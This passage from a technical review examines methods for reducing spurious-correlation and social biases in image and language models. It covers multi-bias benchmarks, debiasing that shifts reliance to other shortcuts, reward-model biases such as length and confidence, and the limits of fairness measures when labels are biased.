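| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶³⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Five of the six combinations of model and dataset still show strong evidence of bias after reweighting. The exception is RoBERTa on QNLI, where the evidence was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterward. For the LSTM on QQP, the evidence became stronger, although the paper's text describes the LSTM p-values as rising.

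P-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the accuracy gap. But because the test examples are the same before and after reweighting, the p-values can be roughly converted into a change in the gap. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the gap shrank from 10–12 standard errors to about 7.5, a reduction of perhaps a quarter to two-fifths. Reweighting therefore helped, but much of the bias remained.

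### Why the bias survives

One possible reason is that the unusual examples lack variety, and giving them extra weight doesn't add any. To balance "nobody" fully in SNLI, each of the 13 unusual examples would need about 364 times the weight of a usual one, almost the same ratio as in UrbanCars.

The unusual examples may also be of lower quality. The first sentences in SNLI describe photographs, which seldom show what anyone's favourite thing is. The word "favorite" therefore mostly appears with the label "neutral", and some of the exceptions may be mistakes. Such mistakes would affect testing as well as training. If unusual test examples are harder or more often mislabelled, even an unbiased model will do worse on them, so some of the measured gap may not be due to bias.

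Serrano and colleagues' third explanation is that balancing single words can unbalance pairs of words. Suppose two words, A and B, occur in sentences labelled "yes" or "no":

| Sentences containing | "Yes" | "No" | "No" after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B only | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Before reweighting, words A and B each favour "yes" by 60 to 40, while sentences containing both are balanced. Doubling the weight of the "no" sentences that contain both words is efficient because it balances A and B at once, at 60 to 60 each. But sentences with both words now favour "no" by two to one, and those with only one still favour "yes" by two to one.

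On the original data, a model that learns these three rules also looks biased towards A's usual label. It correctly labels 40 of the 60 "yes" sentences containing A (67%), but only 20 of the 40 "no" sentences (50%). A model can therefore be biased even when every word is perfectly balanced.

The measured increase for word pairs may not reflect a systematic shift of bias from words to pairs, because uneven weights make any average noisier. If the original imbalance of the SNLI pairs was mostly chance, a fourfold fall in effective sample size would roughly double it, and the measured imbalance did roughly double. A network could still learn from such accidental links.

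Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from language models. Their results support this conclusion for reweighting, which can't supply new sentences, but provide less evidence about adding or rewriting text.

### When the second bias is hidden

When language data contains thousands of word-label correlations, it is hard to tell which ones a model uses after debiasing. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six tasks with exactly two biases each. Three tasks use pairs of number sequences, and in one of these the model must decide which sequence has the larger sum. The other three use English sentences and require the model to recognise synonyms, interpret "and" and "or", or work out what a pronoun refers to.

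The known bias is a particular word or number that is correlated with one label. The hidden bias is an overlap between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both. The debiasing methods receive information only about the known bias, through a "teacher" that uses it to predict the label.

*Example reweighting* multiplies an example's loss by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for the correct label, and rescales the weights within each batch. *Product of experts* adds the teacher's log-probabilities to the model's during training, much as MAVias does with its tag scores. *Confidence regularisation* trains the model to copy the predictions of a model trained without debiasing, after making those predictions less confident on examples where the teacher is confident.

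A model's reliance on a bias is how often its predictions agree with the bias when the bias is unrelated to the right answer. A model that ignores the bias agrees with it 50% of the time. Without debiasing, BERT, an earlier pretrained language model, agreed with the known bias between 85% and 99% of the time. Reweighting and product of experts brought agreement to within three percentage points of 50% on every task. The next table shows the percentage agreement with the hidden bias and the accuracy on test examples with neither bias.

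| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, no debiasing | Accuracy, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater first number | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Greater sum | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Divisibility | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Synonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
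| Logic | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Pronouns | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

Agreement with the hidden bias rose in 15 of the 18 debiasing runs, including all 12 that used reweighting or product of experts. Accuracy when the biases were absent hardly improved anywhere. Debiasing would have looked almost completely successful if only the known bias had been checked.

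This is probably the same mechanism as in the additive rule, where the other bias determines more of the answers once the dominant one is weaker. The effect is largest on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where BERT does no better than guessing and has no core feature to use instead.

Ravichander and colleagues also removed the hidden bias from the data, so that debiasing covered every bias. Reweighting then raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%. Covering every bias therefore helps only if the model can learn the task. As the share of wrong labels in the synonym data grew, models trained after discarding all examples with the known bias relied on the hidden bias more than models trained with any other method.

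The tasks are artificial, and real text contains more than two biases. The switch doesn't seem specific to BERT, since DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, behaved similarly.

### Word overlap in ordinary text

Overlap between two passages is a shortcut in real datasets too, and it competes with word-label correlations. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions that either shortcut could answer, then tested them on questions where only one worked. The models relied more on overlap early in training and more on word-label correlations by the end. A method that infers biases from early mistakes would therefore tend to find overlap and miss the shortcut the models eventually rely on more.

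HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, measures how much a model relies on word overlap. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. PAWS measures the same reliance in models that detect duplicate questions.

*MiMu* tries to reduce several unknown shortcuts in transformers by preventing overconfidence and fixed patterns of attention. It first trains a source model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A target model then learns to imitate the source model's predictions while 10% to 20% of its attention positions are hidden at random. On the remaining positions, its attention must stay close to the source model's. The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, and for BERT trained on QQP and tested on PAWS. Unlike *MiMu*, the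 three older methods had information about overlap.

| Method | HANS | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| *MiMu* | 70.7 | 69.8 | 54.6 |

*MiMu* scores highest on HANS without being given the bias, but only by 1.5 points. On PAWS, part of its gain comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often, which lowers its score on real duplicates by 15 points. Reweighting improves on standard training in both columns. HANS and PAWS test only forms of overlap, so these results don't show how the methods affected word-label correlations.

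*MiMu*'s image results are more informative about several biases. On photographs from nine ImageNet categories with added watermarks, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both, so the method did not reduce one bias by increasing the other.

Alavi also tested PEEL on MNLI and HANS, using rewritten sentences instead of edited images. Standard training reached 59.0%, and training on all 12 types of rewrite reached 64.7%. Selecting the types with PEEL gave 62.4% from a fixed list and 62.8% from the model's own mistakes. The search based on mistakes confirmed only stylistic features. When it is unclear which of many weak cues matter, applying every safe edit may work better than selecting a few. The gain is modest, since guessing gives 50% on HANS.

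### Social biases in large language models

Developers of large language models also try to remove stereotypes about gender, race or religion, usually one kind at a time. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They used each method on each model to target gender, race, religion and profession separately, for a total of 160 experiments. The methods removed a "bias direction" from one or several layers, added instructions to the prompt, or edited weights with BiasEdit, which is unrelated to the image method of that name.

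The tests came from StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. The main score is

coherence × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

where coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. The score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other biases.

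These figures don't show that one stereotype replaced another, because the score can fall with no change in stereotyping. For example, a model with coherence of 90 and *S* of 60 scores 72, but if its coherence falls to 80, it scores 64. Average scores also fell for the targeted bias when the target was race or profession, which suggests general damage. The religion test has only 78 examples, so each example shifts *S* by 1.3 points.

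Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to prefer correct answers to questions about gender, then tested them on nine kinds of social bias in the BBQ benchmark. Half of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half give enough information to name a person. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but the results for physical appearance, in percent, depended on the type of question:

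| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 |

Both changes would follow if the models had become more likely to name someone. Naming someone is harmful when the question doesn't give enough facts, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the additional wrong answers followed stereotypes. The shift also wasn't uniform, since Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose by 11.6 points. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about gender from what the models learned about the question format.

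Removing some biases can also reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased small models only for gender and race but also reports improvements for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. BERT's overall preference for stereotypes fell from 60.5% to 51.9%, where 50% is neutral.

These results resemble the Whac-A-Mole effect, but the mechanism is probably different. In UrbanCars, a model can use the object in place of the background, or the reverse, but a stereotype about gender doesn't help a model answer a question about religion. The biases more likely interact because they share components of the model. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switched off neurons associated with age or gender in the Salamandra model, and measured religion bias changed too. The paper links this change to overlap between the neurons involved in different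 biases. Such interference can increase or reduce other biases, which fits the mixed results.

### Reward models with several biases

*Reward models* are a closer parallel. They score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised length instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

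Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer position by removing one or a few directions from a model's internal features. This method did not work well on the biases for flattery and for certain models' writing styles.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined how correcting for length alone during training affects a chatbot. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (word fragments). With the penalty, answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly, while neither confidence nor accuracy changed without it.

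A correlation between length and confidence would be enough to cause the first of these side effects. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are short, and 80% of the short ones but only 20% of the long ones sound confident. Overall, 50% sound confident. If a penalty raises the share of short answers to 80%, the confident share rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, even if confidence earns no reward. If length and confidence were unrelated, it would stay at 50%. This effect depends on the biases being correlated, whereas the exchange on UrbanCars occurs even when they are independent. The reward model's preference for confident answers may also have contributed to the side effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

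Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because training changes which answers the chatbot gives. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different chatbots or select their answers, then measuring length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough reported evidence to show that it worked.

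Correcting several biases at once looks promising on fixed answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finetuned reward models on examples that countered biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. Their performance on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of cases and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. The combined training did not target flattery, and these figures describe the reward models' choices, not the answers of a chatbot trained with them.

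## Testing a remedy against more biases than it was built for

A remedy may not target every bias in a model, just as the reward-model correction did not target flattery. Most of the benchmarks above cannot show what happens to the untargeted biases, because they contain only one or two biases and the method being tested usually has labels or edits for all of them.

One proposal is to build datasets with more biases, which could serve as harder tests or as training material. For a test, the added attribute must predict the label in the training data, so that the network tends to learn it, and the debiasing method must get no information about it. If the dataset is meant as training material, the attribute must instead be unrelated to the label, so that the network learns to ignore it. For example, putting a watermark on 95% of urban cars and 5% of country cars creates a new shortcut, while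 putting it on a random half of both trains the network to ignore watermarks. Once a remedy has acted on watermarks, good results on watermarked images are not evidence that it works against any other bias.

### Digits with seven biases

De Moura Matos and colleagues name BiasedMNISTv2 as an example of a dataset with more biases, on which they have yet to test their pruning method, BISE. It appears to be a version of a dataset from Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, who call theirs simply Biased MNIST. (The Biased MNIST on which BISE did well is a different dataset, with background colour as its only bias.)

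Each image is a three-by-three grid of cells, with a handwritten digit in one of them. Seven attributes are correlated with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each attribute has ten possible values, and each digit has its own usual value for each attribute. An attribute takes the digit's usual value in 70% of the training images and 10% of the test images, the latter being the rate expected by chance.

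A 70% correlation for a bias with ten values is about as informative as a 95% correlation for a bias with two. At 70%, a digit's usual colour is 21 times as likely to appear with that digit as with any other given digit, compared with 19 times for the two-valued bias at 95%.

Shrestha and colleagues compared seven debiasing methods with standard training, using the same network and tuning procedure for every method on a given dataset. The table shows some of the unbiased accuracies, in percent. Spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs to keep the network from learning one feature at the expense of the others.

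| Method | CelebA hair colour, one bias | Digits, seven biases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| GroupDRO | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 |

Upweighting and GroupDRO are among the best methods on CelebA, where the test involves one bias, but they are the two worst on the digits, which have seven. Learning from Failure ranks last on CelebA but first on the digits, where it is the only one of the seven methods to beat standard training. Choosing a method by its CelebA result would therefore have led to a poor choice for the digits. The CelebA figures come from single runs, but the changes in rank are too large for that to matter much.

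The number of groups helps to explain why weighting does so little good, though not why it does worse than standard training. Seven attributes with ten values each make ten million combinations for every digit. Suppose the training set has 60,000 images, like the original MNIST, and the weights use all seven labels. About 490 images of each digit would then have all seven attributes aligned with the digit and share one group, while nearly every image with three or more conflicting attributes would be alone in its group. Weighting the occupied groups equally can't fill the empty ones. Each attribute would still match the digit in about 59% of the weighted data, compared with 70% before weighting and the 10% at which it would carry no information about the digit.

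### A third bias without labels

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind on photographs. They trained networks on MultiCelebA with labels for gender and age, then also scored them on a third bias, whether the mouth is slightly open. They tuned their settings only for the two-bias task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Aligned on gender and age | Conflicts on gender and age | Conflicts on gender, age and mouth |
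|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.2 | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| GroupDRO | 81.2 | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| Subsampling | 77.1 | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| Upweighting | 79.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Multi-objective method | 82.4 | 82.6 | 70.0 |

After standard training, the model loses 79.2 points from conflicts on gender and age, and another 7.9 when the mouth conflicts too. With upweighting or the multi-objective method, it loses almost nothing from conflicts on gender and age. Practically all of the remaining drop, 15.3 points for upweighting and 12.6 for the multi-objective method, appears only when the mouth also conflicts.

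These differences understate the effect of the mouth, because the middle column includes both images where the mouth aligns and images where it conflicts. About 0.07% of the training images conflict on all three biases, or roughly 47 of the 150 that conflict on gender and age. If the proportion is the same in the test set, upweighting must score about 86% where only gender and age conflict, 22 points more than where all three do. For the multi-objective method, the gap would be about 18 points.

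It is harder to tell how much of this gap comes from a shortcut. An open mouth often goes with a smile, which lifts the cheeks, so high cheekbones may be harder to see when the mouth is closed. Kim and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a network trained with labels for all three biases. Any gap that remained in that network would probably reflect the difficulty of the faces, and the rest of the original gap would come from leaving out the mouth labels.

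The method keeps its lead when a bias it had no labels for is added to the test. The researchers take this as evidence that it scales to more than two biases, but the result doesn't support a claim that broad, because nobody trained the method on the eight groups that three labelled biases would create.

### Covering four biases out of eight

Alavi tested the effect of biases that a remedy doesn't cover more directly by adding four new artificial biases to the cat and dog images: a second corner patch, a central dot shaped like + or ×, a thin stripe and a small checkerboard. As before, each of the eight biases agreed with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The third and fourth columns each average over the 15 groups in which at least one of the four named biases conflicts with the label and the other four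 all align with it.

| Biases covered | In-distribution | Only original biases conflict | Only new biases conflict | All four new biases conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 17.0 |
| Original four | 99.2 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| New four | 98.7 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All eight | 72.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Applying a remedy for the original four biases lowers average accuracy by 42.4 points in the groups where only the new biases conflict. Eleven of these 15 groups get significantly worse and none improves. In-distribution accuracy falls by less than one point, so measuring it would hardly reveal these losses.

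Counting votes reproduces the new average quite well. Once the original biases are covered, the four new ones have similar saliences and easily outweigh the animal. In four groups, one new bias conflicts and the other three outvote it, so the answer is right. In five groups, three or four conflict, so the answer is wrong. In the remaining six, two conflict and the vote is tied. If half of the answers in these tied groups are right, the average is 7/15, or 46.7%.

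This result is evidence against using extra biases as training material. Learning to ignore four attributes did not lead the network to ignore four others, and learning to ignore one corner patch did not even help it ignore the other. However, the experiment is an extreme case because the original network did not use the animal at all. A network that already relied heavily on the core feature would lose less, as the bird photographs showed.

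Alavi also tried the adversarial network that generates its own edits. In one run, it raised accuracy from 8.0% to 81.4% on examples where all four new biases conflicted, but lowered it from 91.5% to 23.8% where all four original ones did, a drop that testing only the new biases would have missed.

### Checking answers and checking scores

Changing one attribute at a time and counting how many answers change can miss remaining biases. On the network with eight biases, this check detected no biases in three of five runs. Randomising a single bias changed at most 1.3% of the answers, although the network was wrong on every image where all eight biases conflicted.

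Reversing one bias does not change the network's answer, because the remaining biases outweigh it, as in the earlier example with two biases. With eight biases of salience 2.94 and a core feature of 0.99, which corresponds to the 73% accuracy that the animal alone allows, a fully aligned image has a margin of 24.5. Reversing one bias lowers the margin by 5.9, to 18.6, and it would take five reversals to change the answer. The probability of the right label also barely changes, staying above 99.999999%. The check therefore has to use the score before the network converts it into a probability, because reversing one bias shifts that score by 5.9 however many other biases support the answer.

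By this measure, two or three rounds of search and retraining revealed all eight biases in every run. Covering them raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 71.2%.

The score is so sensitive that the choice of comparison matters. Alavi had used slight changes in brightness and blur as null edits in the search that starts from the network's own mistakes. These were later shown to be too weak by placebo edits, which make the same kind of change as a real edit but leave the attribute's value alone, for example by replacing one forest with another. The check wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos. It also confirmed 9 of 28 biases that the network had already been retrained to ignore.

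This happens partly because the search picks images on which the network is unusually confident or unusually unsure, so any large edit tends to move their scores back towards the average. When Alavi also required each edit to beat a placebo, both kinds of false alarm disappeared and all 34 genuine first-round findings remained. Alavi added this correction after the main results, but it takes little extra work and is worth adopting.

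A formal guarantee based on counting changed answers can also seem more reassuring than it is. Alavi uses the rate at which audited edits change a model's answers to derive an upper limit on the model's error on edited images. On the bird photographs, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, and the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. But the limit holds only for images with one edit at a time and does not cover biases outside the list. For the network with eight biases, the limit could be low and correct even if the network failed completely on images with eight conflicts.

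### How to extend a test

Anyone extending UrbanCars with a watermark and a colour tint should first check that a network would use the new attributes, as with MultiCelebA. Alavi had to try six settings for the new marks on the cats and dogs because the network ignored some of the fainter marks. The additions must also leave the car visible.

A test should include biases of different strengths, because the strength can affect whether good methods score better than bad ones. *OccamNets* (2022), a paper on networks designed to favour simple hypotheses, compared several methods on Biased MNIST at four bias strengths. At 75%, all of them had similar accuracies. At 90% and above, the paper's own design did best when combined with a method that encourages similar predictions across groups, and its lead was largest at 99%. The threshold is not universal, though, since Shrestha and colleagues had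 already found large differences at 70% with other networks and methods.

Tests should also vary the correlation between biases. In UrbanCars, the seven-bias digits and the eight-bias cats and dogs, the biases are drawn independently, so testing on these datasets can't reveal how well a remedy handles correlated biases. A second version of the UrbanCars training set could put 2% of images in the group with both conflicts and 3% in each group with only one. Each bias would be as common as before, but the two would be correlated as in the earlier calculation.

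One bias should then be held out. It stays in the training images at full strength, but the method gets no labels or edits for it, and nobody chooses settings using validation images balanced on it, since that would give the method indirect information about the bias. Each bias should be held out in turn, because a remedy may happen to do well on one of them. With seven biases and three runs each, that means training 21 networks per method.

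Interpreting the results requires two more networks. One has standard training and shows how much the held-out bias mattered before the remedy. The other is trained with a version of the remedy that covers every bias, and shows how much accuracy the core feature alone allows. In Alavi's table, for instance, the second network shows that 72.5% is about the best accuracy one could expect where the new biases conflict, so even a perfect remedy would have fallen well short of the original 89.7%.

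### The cost of reporting every group

Seven two-valued biases and two labels make 2⁸ = 256 groups. With 50 images per group, the test set needs 12,800 images, and images of the rarest combinations would have to be composed because almost none exist. If a group's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is still √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 625 images per group, or 160,000 in all.

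This noise affects worst-group accuracy most, because that metric is the lowest of 256 measured accuracies. If a classifier is exactly 90% accurate in every group and each group has 50 images, its lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 76%. A low minimum is therefore weak evidence of a bias unless the classifier also does badly on new images from the same group.

Measuring the separate effect of each bias takes far fewer images. If all groups are equally large, we can compare the 6,400 images that conflict on a bias to the 6,400 that align on it, and the standard error of the difference is at most 0.9 points. This comparison averages over the other six biases, so it would show if a method had reduced one bias while strengthening another, but not if two conflicts together were unusually harmful. Testing only images with no conflicts, one, two or all seven requires 60 groups instead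 of 256, so the same 12,800 images give about 213 per group and a standard error of 3.4 points.

Most of the problem disappears when a program can add the biases exactly. Alavi rendered the same 2,000 test images in all 256 combinations of the eight biases, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points per group. Differences between groups are even more precise because every group shows the same animals.

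Ordinary data rarely allow this, and they can contain far more groups. Shrestha and colleagues also used GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, divided at its finest level into 133,328 groups. Its designers split the test questions by whether their answers are common or rare for their group, then compare average accuracy on the two sets. This comparison is practical, but a model can fail in hundreds of groups without changing either average much.

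## What these experiments can show about fairness in real use

A good experiment with several biases shows that a model's errors in the tested groups depend less on the tested attributes than before. If background and object no longer affect accuracy on UrbanCars, the remedy has worked in that sense. Concluding that a model is fair to the people it is used to judge takes several more steps, any of which can fail even if the experiment was sound.

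### Benchmark biases are stronger and more common

Every UrbanCars image has a background that points to one of the two labels. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that ordinary data are different, and they separate two properties of a bias. The *magnitude* describes a single value of the attribute, such as a forest background. It measures how far that value shifts the distribution of labels *y*:

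magnitude of value *a* = Σ P(*y*) ln(P(*y*) / P(*y* | *a*))

The *prevalence* describes the dataset. It is the share of examples that have a value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

For a 95% bias with two equally common labels, the magnitude is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83. Both types of background in UrbanCars have this magnitude, so the prevalence is 1. A photo collection could have one person per picture, half of them men, and skateboards in 4% of the pictures. If 90% of the people pictured with skateboards are men, the value "skateboard" has a magnitude of 0.51, but "no skateboard" has one of only 0.0006, because the absence of a skateboard barely changes the odds that the person is a man. The bias is strong, but its prevalence is 0.04.

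With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for skateboards and gender in COCO, and 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of scores from a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The benchmarks they compared all had a prevalence of 1. CelebA contains real photographs, but it follows the benchmark pattern when heavy make-up is the label and gender is the bias. A good result on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data like COCO.

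Each of these figures describes a single attribute, but a photograph without a skateboard may still contain a handbag or a tie. Most images can therefore have at least one biased value even when each bias is rare. If 20 independent attributes each had a prevalence of 0.08, about 81% of images would have at least one.

The distinction matters most for methods that infer the bias from a second network's mistakes. The table shows average percentage accuracy on balanced test sets of digits with coloured backgrounds. The column headings give the number of colours tied to a digit and how often each appears with its digit.

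| Method | Ten colours, 98% | One colour, 98% | Ten colours, 50% | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.4 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 64.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Learning from Failure with shuffled patches | 68.0 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Learning from Failure helps in the first column, which resembles the benchmarks, but lowers the score by more than 20 points in each of the others. When few images contain a strong bias, the deliberately biased network learns the digits themselves from the remaining images. Its loss on those images is low, so the method gives them little weight when training the main network, even though they are the best images for learning shapes.

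Kuang and colleagues correct this by cutting the biased network's training images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the shape of the digit but keeps the colour. This recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, though average accuracy remains slightly below that of standard training in the last three columns. The main gain is on images that conflict with the bias. With one biased colour, accuracy on these images rises from 85.3% under standard training to 90.5%.

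Results on existing datasets are mixed. Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 76.4% to 73.0%, but raised it on CivilComments from 50.9% to 59.5% and on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1%. GroupDRO, which had bias labels, did better on all three. So the experiments are mostly evidence against methods that guess the bias, and provide little evidence about methods that are given it. They also test one bias attribute at a time. Anyone who doesn't know how biased a dataset is should at least run the method on data with no planted bias and measure any loss in accuracy.

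### When the records are wrong

All the measures so far compare predictions with recorded labels. These labels are nearly always right for pictures of trucks, but labels for people often record earlier human decisions, such as who was hired or arrested, which may themselves be unfair. A model can reproduce this *label bias* and still pass every test above.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. The records list all 500 qualified people in group A but only 300 of the 500 in group B, and they list nobody who is unqualified. A model that matches these records is 100% accurate in both groups when measured against them. It selects 30% of group B, although 50% are qualified. The table compares this model with two others. All three classify everyone in group A correctly.

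| Selected in group B | Agreement with records | Share of qualified people selected | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 on record | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| The 300 on record and 200 others at random | 80% | 71% | 71% |
| All 500 qualified people | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The ideal model in the last row looks worse than the one that copies the records. It appears to select 200 unqualified people from group B and none from group A, so an auditor might accuse it of favouring group B.

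Comparing selection rates would reveal the shortfall, because it doesn't use the labels. But it can't show whether the records are wrong or the groups really differ. Equalising the rates doesn't necessarily repair the damage either. In the middle row, 143 of the 200 extra people selected are unqualified, and true accuracy is lower than before.

Equal selection rates do work in the special case where prejudice lowers everyone's score in group B by the same amount. The order within the group is then still correct, so a lower threshold selects exactly the right 500 people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates lending with such a uniform shift. Equal selection rates removed all the disparities there, but the paper calls this an artefact of the simulation. The other fairness constraints failed because they depend on the biased labels.

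Wrong labels can also harm fairness more than a group's underrepresentation in the training data, the problem that most debiasing methods address. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data.

A gap measured with biased labels can shrink while the real gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline regions of an image, scored by how much the predicted region overlaps with the labelled one. On CelebA, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured with the biased labels, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured with clean labels. Tuning a remedy to close the measured gap could therefore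 make the real one larger.

Sometimes the true outcome is known only for some people. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that optimising a decision rule for fairness among accepted people can hide the disparity in the whole population. Predicting the missing outcomes allows the fairness measure to include everyone, but prediction errors then distort it.

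Another approach is to rely less on the old decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes basing predictions on criteria that experts define for the outcome of interest. That helps only if the criteria are sound, which again the records can't establish.

### Accuracy, error rates and selection rates

Even with correct labels, worst-group accuracy is not the same as a fairness criterion. One such criterion, *equal selection rates* (also called statistical or demographic parity), requires the model to select the same share of each group. Another, *equal error rates*, requires it to reject the same share of qualified people in every group and accept the same share of unqualified people in every group.

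In a hypothetical example, a model judges two groups of 100 people, and half of each group is qualified. The model makes ten mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 90% for both. In group A it rejects ten qualified people, and in group B it accepts ten unqualified ones. It therefore selects 40 people from A and 60 from B, and qualified people are wrongly rejected only in A. Splitting each group by label (qualified or unqualified), as in the older convention, reveals this difference. Worst-group accuracy is then 80%, so no error rate exceeds 20% in either group.

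Equal error rates and equal selection rates can conflict. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, a perfectly accurate model has equal error rates but unequal selection rates. Which criterion matters depends on the decision and on why the groups differ, so it can't be determined from accuracy results alone. In the UrbanCars test set, urban and country cars are equally common against every background, so a perfect classifier would satisfy both criteria and the conflict doesn't appear.

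### Does the model exaggerate the bias?

*Bias amplification* is the extent to which a model's predictions associate an attribute with a group more strongly than the data do. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) extended this idea to combinations of attributes. In imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities, pictures of unloading show mostly men, and so do pictures taken indoors, but pictures of unloading indoors show mostly women, often with laundry or dishes.

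For each combination of attributes *m* and group *g*, the bias score is

number of images with *m* and *g* / number of images with *m* and any group

For every combination in which the group is over-represented in training, the measure subtracts the score in the training labels from the score in the model's predictions on test images. It then averages the absolute differences. If women appear in 60% of training images with both a computer and a keyboard, and in 70% of the model's predictions for that combination, the difference is 10 points.

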